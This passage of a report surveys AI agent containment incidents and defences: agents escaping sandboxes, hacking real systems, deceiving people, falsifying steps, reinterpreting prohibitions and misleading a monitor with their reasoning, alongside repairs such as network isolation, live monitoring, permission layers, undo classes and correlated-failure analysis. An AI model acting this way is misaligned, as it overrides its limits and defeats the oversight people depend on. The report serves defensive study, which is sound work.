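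The internal research model had stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. When the researchers later reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original run had been lucky.

The other incidents also suggest that configuration errors were not the only cause. AISI's agents deceived real people even though AISI had told them nothing false about the internet. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate way to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. At OpenAI, many agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Others, with the same kind of task and the same gap in the sandbox, found the same message board but refused to take part, so the circumstances did not force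 agents to join.

There are limits to what anyone can infer here, because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches a decision, and its answers depend on how people word their questions. Mythos 5 was also an outlier, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they evaluated from OpenAI's agents contained steps the agent had falsified, all on a small scale.

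On balance, the September view is better. The configuration explains how Anthropic's agents got onto the internet, but not what they did there, and having access didn't excuse it. A company that blamed only the configuration would fix the connection and then release an equally reckless model. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

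### Closing the connection and checking the seal

On August 31 Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to adopt a list of practices that it also follows. OpenAI and AISI made similar changes. Most of the evidence that the changes work comes from the organisations that made them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs, and METR had not reported on its investigation of Anthropic's incidents when Anthropic published its September assessment.

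The first practice is to give the sandbox no internet access by default. It may contact only the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. This limits the damage from forgotten settings, because somebody has to open any other connection deliberately. AISI now wants a justification for each one. In October Anthropic went further and cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its other measures reliably catch misbehaviour.

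The rule would have prevented Anthropic's four hacking incidents if Irregular's environment had followed it, but not OpenAI's, because those sandboxes already had no direct internet connection. The rule also limits testing, because some abilities can't be measured offline. For example, the public benchmarks that developers use to compare how well models search the web run on the live internet.

Because a default can fail unnoticed, Anthropic also requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. In the simplest check, a program inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if it gets an answer. This would probably have exposed the open connection in January. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise this closely, the sandbox stays offline, and ideally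 a second sandbox surrounds the first.

Anthropic's search of its recent evaluations suggests that checking sandboxes is worth the effort. The search found mistakes in how sandboxes were set up, and models had exploited them, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. A routine check can't find a flaw that nobody knows about. Having the model attack the sandbox first may reveal some of these flaws, but OpenAI's agents needed thousands of attempts and a good deal of cooperation to get as far as they did, which a short test won't reproduce.

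### Solvable tasks and clear instructions

Two of the repairs aim to give the model less reason to look for ways around its restrictions. One is to confirm that every task has a solution. Impossible tasks made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the discussion, which is good evidence that they encourage misconduct, although agents also spend longer on them and so have more time to misbehave. AISI has added checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This should reduce misconduct but not eliminate it, because some of AISI's agents also misbehaved on solvable tasks.

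Nobody can prove in advance that every hacking exercise is solvable, so an agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding the part of its training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The harness must also provide a stop command that works. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, but the command was broken, and training could not have fixed it.

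The other fix is to the wording of prompts. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to state each boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the sandbox fails to block access. Earlier, Anthropic had instead told the model that it had no internet access. If such a claim turns out to be false, it gives the agent no guidance about what to do next, and it may even support the idea that whatever the agent has reached must be simulated.

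Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident are the best controlled evidence for any of these repairs. The researchers changed one thing at a time and measured how often the model engaged with the real company's system:

| What the researchers added | Engaged at all | Attacked or changed something |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
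| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Knowing that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, but an explicit prohibition changed it substantially. These results cover only one model in one scenario. Each row appears to be based on about 48 reruns, judging by the percentages. If so, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

A model prone to biased reasoning may also find reasons why an instruction doesn't apply. In later tests, Anthropic found that some models reinterpreted a plain prohibition, for instance by reasoning that publishing a package in a registry isn't really an attack. An instruction also covers only what its author anticipated, as the Philadelphia police found.

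### Live monitoring

A live monitor watches a run as it happens and can stop it. It is the only one of these repairs that could respond to an unforeseen gap. Anthropic's version looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism of OpenAI by Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. He said OpenAI had assessed the risk only once, at the start, although a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities. Alabi wants each new ability to trigger a fresh decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

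OpenAI now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe ones, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules address the failure on June 27, when the alarm worked but the people who received it let the evaluation continue.

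Both companies have tested their monitors on the incidents. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's new live monitor reliably caught the behaviour in its hacking incidents, and its measures blocked every case in the October report. These results are encouraging, but the developers already knew what had happened, and recognising a new kind of attack is harder.

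In another of Anthropic's tests, a monitor that examines records after the fact failed because it was given Mythos 5's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The action reviewer in Claude Code, which never receives an agent's explanations, would have denied 66% of the same actions.

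Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor catch harm. The after-the-fact monitor caught the internal research model only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Claude Code's reviewer would have blocked just 7% of that model's actions, probably because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which the reviewer's instructions allow. It seems sensible to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, because they would make different mistakes.

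### Stronger isolation and better models

Shared services and trusted software call for changes to the sandbox itself. OpenAI is moving programs that process a model's output into isolated environments of their own, on the assumption that an agent may take control of them. It has also added network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service no longer opens the way to the internet or to other internal networks. Anthropic has retired shared internal services, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to more robust sandboxes. (How much such layers add to one another depends on whether they fail separately.)

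There is little evidence yet about how well this works. Anthropic found no recent evaluation in which a model had broken through its own sandbox software to reach forbidden resources outside. This is encouraging, but most of those models had no particular reason to try. OpenAI says it now has models attack its isolation continuously, which should eventually produce better evidence than a lack of observed breakouts.

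Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The models must improve too, and there are signs that they have. Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In tasks that an agent could not complete without testing the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in its training but hasn't found a single root cause.

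OpenAI found an even larger effect without retraining the model. When it ran its hacking evaluation with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This benefits ordinary users, but it helps testers less because they deliberately remove some of these protections to find out what the model can do.

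The figures for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Such models may be harmless on the real internet if they never mistake it for a simulation, but Mythos 5 stated that the real internet was simulated and published the package there.

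## How do the two work together, and what do they cost?

A sandbox and a policy can cover each other's gaps because they act at different times. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code decides before a command runs whether to allow it, based on the command's text and sometimes a model's judgement, while the operating system limits what the program can reach once it is running. Some decisions depend on facts that are available to neither the sandbox nor the policy, so a person must make them.

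### One repair, layer by layer

Suppose the calendar on Noor's chess club website shows every game an hour late. She asks Codex, running on her laptop, to repair it and publish the fix. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers: the sandbox determines what the agent can do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask first. With the default sandbox and Auto-review turned on, the task could go like this:

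1. Codex finds that the project folder is under version control, so it recommends settings that let the agent edit files there. For a folder with no earlier versions to return to, it would recommend read-only access.
2. The agent reads the program, runs its tests and finds the faulty line. This all happens inside the sandbox, without network access, so nobody has to approve it.
3. The agent searches the web for the error message. By default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which lowers the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it.
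4. The agent edits the file and reruns the tests, again without review.
5. It tries to save the fix in the project's version history. The sandbox makes that history read-only, so the agent has to ask for permission to step outside.
6. The reviewer decides. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical ones. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action does not run.
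7. The agent asks for network access to publish the fix, and the reviewer checks this request in the same way.

Two problems could get through. Instead of repairing the program, the agent might delete the test that fails, and the reviewer would not catch this because it does not check edits inside the folder. The agent might also change the website at a bad time, such as ten minutes before a tournament. Noor could catch both problems if she looked at the changes before they went live. The surest way to ensure she does is to keep the website's password where the agent cannot reach it, so that the agent can prepare the fix but only Noor can publish it. Similarly, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the project's software and removes them before the agent starts.

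### Permissions that follow the task

Noor's sandbox has the same limits whether she asks for a repair or a summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends permissions that cover only the current task and change with it, with explicit authorisation for anything wider. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), such permissions can restrict which tools the agent knows about, block a tool the current step doesn't need, and limit the arguments of a call, the amount of data returned, and the authority a second agent inherits.

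Aethelgard mainly limits which tools the agent knows about. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built it for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent (one version of the paper calls the system AgentWarden). OpenClaw offers at least 15 tools in every session, although summarising a document may take only one. Aethelgard narrows the choice in four steps:

1. A small model reads the user's first message and sorts the task into one of six types, such as summarising or email. In about 12% of sessions it is not confident enough, and the agent gets only tools for reading and searching.
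2. The system tells the agent about the tools for that type and disables the rest.
3. A router checks every tool call. Fixed rules always block shell commands and the creation of further agents. The small model from the first step then examines the calls that pass, except those to tools known to be safe, such as the ones for reading and searching.
4. A learning program uses the records of past sessions to find the smallest set of tools that each type of task needs.

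The learning program uses trial and error to maximise the reward U − 0.3C − 5P. U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the share of offered tools that the agent did not use, and P is the number of blocked calls. One blocked call therefore lowers the reward by five times as much as a success raises it.

This part failed in production testing, where both trained versions offered the agent a single tool, a memory search, for every type of task. Sidik and Rokach blame the training simulator, which rewarded them when the agent used a high share of the tools offered. That is easy to achieve by offering only one. Aethelgard now detects the problem and falls back on handwritten lists. In a test of 100 tasks, these lists raised the share of offered tools that the agent used from 7.8% under OpenClaw's default to 17.7%.

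The main experiment had 500 generated tasks, 100 of them adversarial. The router blocked 26.2% of the 447 tool calls, including all 70 shell commands. It stopped 38 of the adversarial tasks, the agent's model refused another 54, and the last 8 led to no dangerous tool call. The router also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. The ban on shell commands would seriously hinder Noor, because the agent could not have run the calendar's tests.

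On the AgentDojo benchmark, Aethelgard barely reduced the attack success rate, from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool results, while Aethelgard governs tool calls. But most kinds of damage still require a tool call, and Aethelgard, like other tool allow-lists, gives little protection when the attack uses a tool that the task also needs.

When several people set permissions, the order of the rules matters. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a harness that answers each proposed call with "allow", "deny" or "ask". It goes through the rules in this order:

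1. Fixed prohibitions deny the most dangerous actions.
2. In a read-only session, the harness denies every tool that could change something.
3. Denials for this particular run apply.
4. The rules of the user or the host application apply, and the first match decides.
5. The rules of the chosen mode apply. One mode, for example, allows edits in the project but asks before broad use of the shell or the network.
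6. If no rule matches, the harness asks when the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

Suppose Noor generally allows edits in her project but forbids changes to the members' addresses for this run. Her denial takes precedence over the general permission. Claude Code treats some settings differently. According to Anthropic, it merges the administrators' list of commands that may run outside the sandbox with the developers' own lists, so a developer can always add exceptions.

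Agentao's order is weakest at its last step, where a tool that someone has wrongly described as harmless runs without confirmation. Jin and colleagues offer a harness that makes clear who allowed what and keeps a record, but they do not promise safety.

### Five responses to a doubtful action

When an action looks doubtful, the system can do more than refuse it.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
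|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action breaks a clear rule | The agent may give up or keep retrying |
| Suggest another route | A safer action would do the same job | Somebody has to know the safer action |
| Ask a person | The decision depends on something only that person knows | People tire of questions |
| Run it on a copy | The effects stay on the computer but are hard to predict | The copy cannot show what happens outside |
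| Run it and keep the means to undo it | The old state is saved and nobody else has acted on the new one | Undoing may fail or erase later work |

The first two combine well. In an example from *MemTX* (2026), an agent may not issue a refund until it has determined whether the customer is entitled to one. A blocked call returns the reason, so the agent can check and try again.

Caper reviews one command at a time by running it in a snapshot. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a whole task. It applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox, and records which results influenced which later steps. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either makes the file changes real and releases what is in the outbox, or discards it all.

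This catches problems that can't be seen in any single step. In one case, a sandbox would allow a clean-up command because it stays inside the permitted folder, but Cordon discards the deletions because they would remove more files than the policy allows. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, all of which caused harm without protection. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected 5 more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

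An outbox that holds emails until the end of the task also does not work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

### What can be undone?

Being able to undo an action takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that deleting a database destroys the information needed to restore it. Tools in its design therefore have three parts: one saves what a reversal would need, one carries out the action, and one reverses it. The exceptions are emails to outsiders and payments, which have no reversal part.

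Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a suggested response:

- R0, no effect, such as reading a file: the agent may act.
- R1, restorable, such as an edit to a private file with a saved copy: the agent may act and then report it.
- R2, compensable, where a further action at a known cost leads to an acceptable result: the agent asks, or stays within a budget approved in advance.
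- R3, hard to recover, such as a change to somebody's access rights: the agent asks every time.
- R4, irreversible, such as disclosing private data: the agent never acts on its own authority.

An action belongs in R1 only if the old state is saved in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or used the new state. The last condition excludes many actions that seem reversible, such as posting a public message, because people who read the message may remember it after it is deleted.

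Undoing an agent's changes can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi let a simulated colleague edit a file after the agent had changed it, then restored the saved copy, which erased the colleague's work every time. A method that removes only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work when the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

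The classes are partly judgement calls. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, and the ratings matched the original labels in only 75 cases. Most of the other ratings were more severe than the labels. The right class can also depend on context. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

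A response to an irreversible action is useful only before the action happens. The system can refuse, propose a reversible substitute (archiving an email instead of deleting it), ask, try a deletion on a copy first, or hold the action until it has checked the rest of the task.

Rolling back an agent's memory without undoing its actions can lead it to repeat them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always return an agent's memory to an earlier point, while changes to the world can be reversed only sometimes. An agent whose memory is restored to just before a payment, for example, may pay twice. Cordon guards against this by giving each outgoing action an identifier, so that a restart does not send it again.

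### Robots cannot go back

A response to a robot's movement comes too late to prevent it, so what engineers call rollback is a new movement, such as releasing an object and pulling back the arm. That movement can also go wrong. Stopping may be dangerous too, because a care robot that freezes halfway through lifting someone leaves them hanging. Its designers have to plan beforehand how it will set the person down.

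*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer between a robot's planner and its motors. Before a movement, this layer can allow, deny or modify it, or refer it to a person. Modifying suits robots well. For example, a robot may be allowed to grasp a cup, but more slowly and with less force if people are nearby. During the movement, the layer monitors the sensors and can pause or stop the robot, move it to a safe position or hand control to a person. In one scenario, the robot pauses when somebody walks into its working area and resumes once the area is clear.

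Qin and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 1,000 trials per method. Their system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, the same share as two simpler filters. The filters did nothing about violations that arose during a movement, whereas the new system detected 61.3% of them. The system recovered in some way, such as by retrying, from 90.7% of failures, but it successfully returned to a safe earlier state in only 53.3%.

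Qin and colleagues set the chance of detection themselves, at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in four kinds of environment, which averages 60%, so the detection rate is not really a finding. The worst result, 24.8% for people who came too close, also comes from the setup, because the system looked for people in only one of the four environments. The simulation does show that checks before a movement cannot replace monitoring during it, but it provides no evidence of how well real sensors would detect a person.

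### What the protection costs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure a permission system by false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. The available figures are incomplete and depend heavily on the system's design.

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Fixed rules add almost none, while models add more. Aethelgard added an average of 340 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo, and Sapien made long office tasks take about a quarter longer but caused few of them to fail. Chen and colleagues report that tasks took roughly a quarter less time with Cordon, not counting waits for approval. They timed the 45 risky workflows, though, so ordinary work may not see the same reduction.

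Interruptions can be a greater burden than added computing time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two benchmarks and found that their rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, covering more than one in five tool calls. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving copies of files so that the agent could act without asking eliminated only one of the 1,904 requests, because very few actions met the conditions.

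Researchers have studied upkeep the least. Somebody has to revise the 536 labels when the tools change, add websites to the allow-lists when projects need them, and find out which rules block legitimate work.

Users may also switch protection off, which loses them all of its benefit. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex users before Auto-review had to choose between frequent requests for approval and full access with little oversight. For example, a hypothetical strict check stops 95% of dangerous actions when it is on, but users turn it off in 40% of sessions. If the danger is the same in every session, it stops 57% overall (0.95 × 0.60). A milder check that stops 80% and stays on in 95% of sessions stops 76%. Developers who publish only the 95% and 80% figures would recommend the strict check, even though it stops fewer dangerous actions overall.

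### When checks help the agent succeed

Checks do not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an agent that handles airline customer service in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a booking database. The airline's policy appears only in the agent's instructions, so the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

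The researchers added four small programs, which they call gates. Before the agent changes a booking, a gate looks up the relevant records and, without using a language model, checks one rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation. If the change breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and sends the agent the reason. The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without, then repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with 15 new runs per task.

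| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 750 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for GPT-4o-mini is solid because it was almost the same in the new runs. Most of it came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because the researchers did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which may break such rules less often.

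The researchers also audited a set of five gates, these four plus one they had left out. The cancellation gate contributed the most, blocking 161 changes, all of them correctly. It also stopped a customer from getting a forbidden cancellation by giving false information, because it relied on the records and not on what the customer said. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Removing any single gate other than the cancellation gate slightly raised the success rate. A block also does not ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

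Similar gains are likely only if the tool accepts forbidden requests, a program can test the rule from existing records, and the tasks tempt the agent to break it. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in a gate. A shop whose refund tool doesn't enforce the refund limit could expect an improvement, but Noor could not, because no record shows whether a repair to her calendar is good.

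Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so new tasks would be a fairer test. They also did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions, which might have achieved part of the gain.

### When both layers fail at once

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of two layers. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, it seems that only 1% should get past both (0.1 × 0.1). This is correct only if the failures are independent, so that a miss by the first layer makes a miss by the second no more likely. The general formula is:

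P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions and their failures are independent, about 10 actions get through both. If a shared cause makes both layers miss the same 60 actions, those 60 get through, along with about 2 others by coincidence. The total of 62 is about six times what independent failures would produce, although each layer still misses only 100 actions on its own. If the two layers always miss the same actions, the second adds no protection.

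The same error can occur when one layer has several chances to detect a violation. Qin and colleagues note that if a monitor detects a violation with probability *s* at each check, it will detect it within *k* checks with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For *s* = 0.6 and three checks, that is 93.6%. But if a shelf hides a person from the robot's camera, the second and third checks will probably miss the person too.

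Agents' protections share causes of failure in several ways:

- One setting can control both layers. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges its permission rules for files into the sandbox's configuration. A rule that mistakenly lets the agent edit a folder therefore also opens that folder to every sandboxed command.
- One decision can remove a layer. If a reviewer wrongly lets a command run outside the sandbox, the sandbox cannot correct the mistake.
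- Both layers can depend on the same information. A vague request may mislead the model that writes the policy and the model that reviews the actions, especially if they are copies of the same model.
- Both can depend on a shared service, as OpenAI's isolated containers did in July 2026.
- People relax one layer because they trust the other. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes the assumption that the built-in sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake.

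An attacker raises the combined miss rate by looking for actions that both layers miss. A layer also doesn't always have a single miss rate to multiply, since auto mode's ranged from 6% to 81% depending on the test.

Layers that work by different means share fewer causes of failure. Sidik and Rokach found that shell commands in one agent framework could run without passing through Aethelgard. A sandbox enforced by the operating system could have limited those commands, but a better router would not have helped.

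Testers can find out what a second layer adds only by giving it the actions that got past the first. The Aethelgard experiment did not do this. Sidik and Rokach describe the model's refusals and the router's blocks as additive, but the 54 tasks that the model refused never reached the router. Running the same attacks with each layer off in turn, then with both on, would show how many attacks only one layer can stop.
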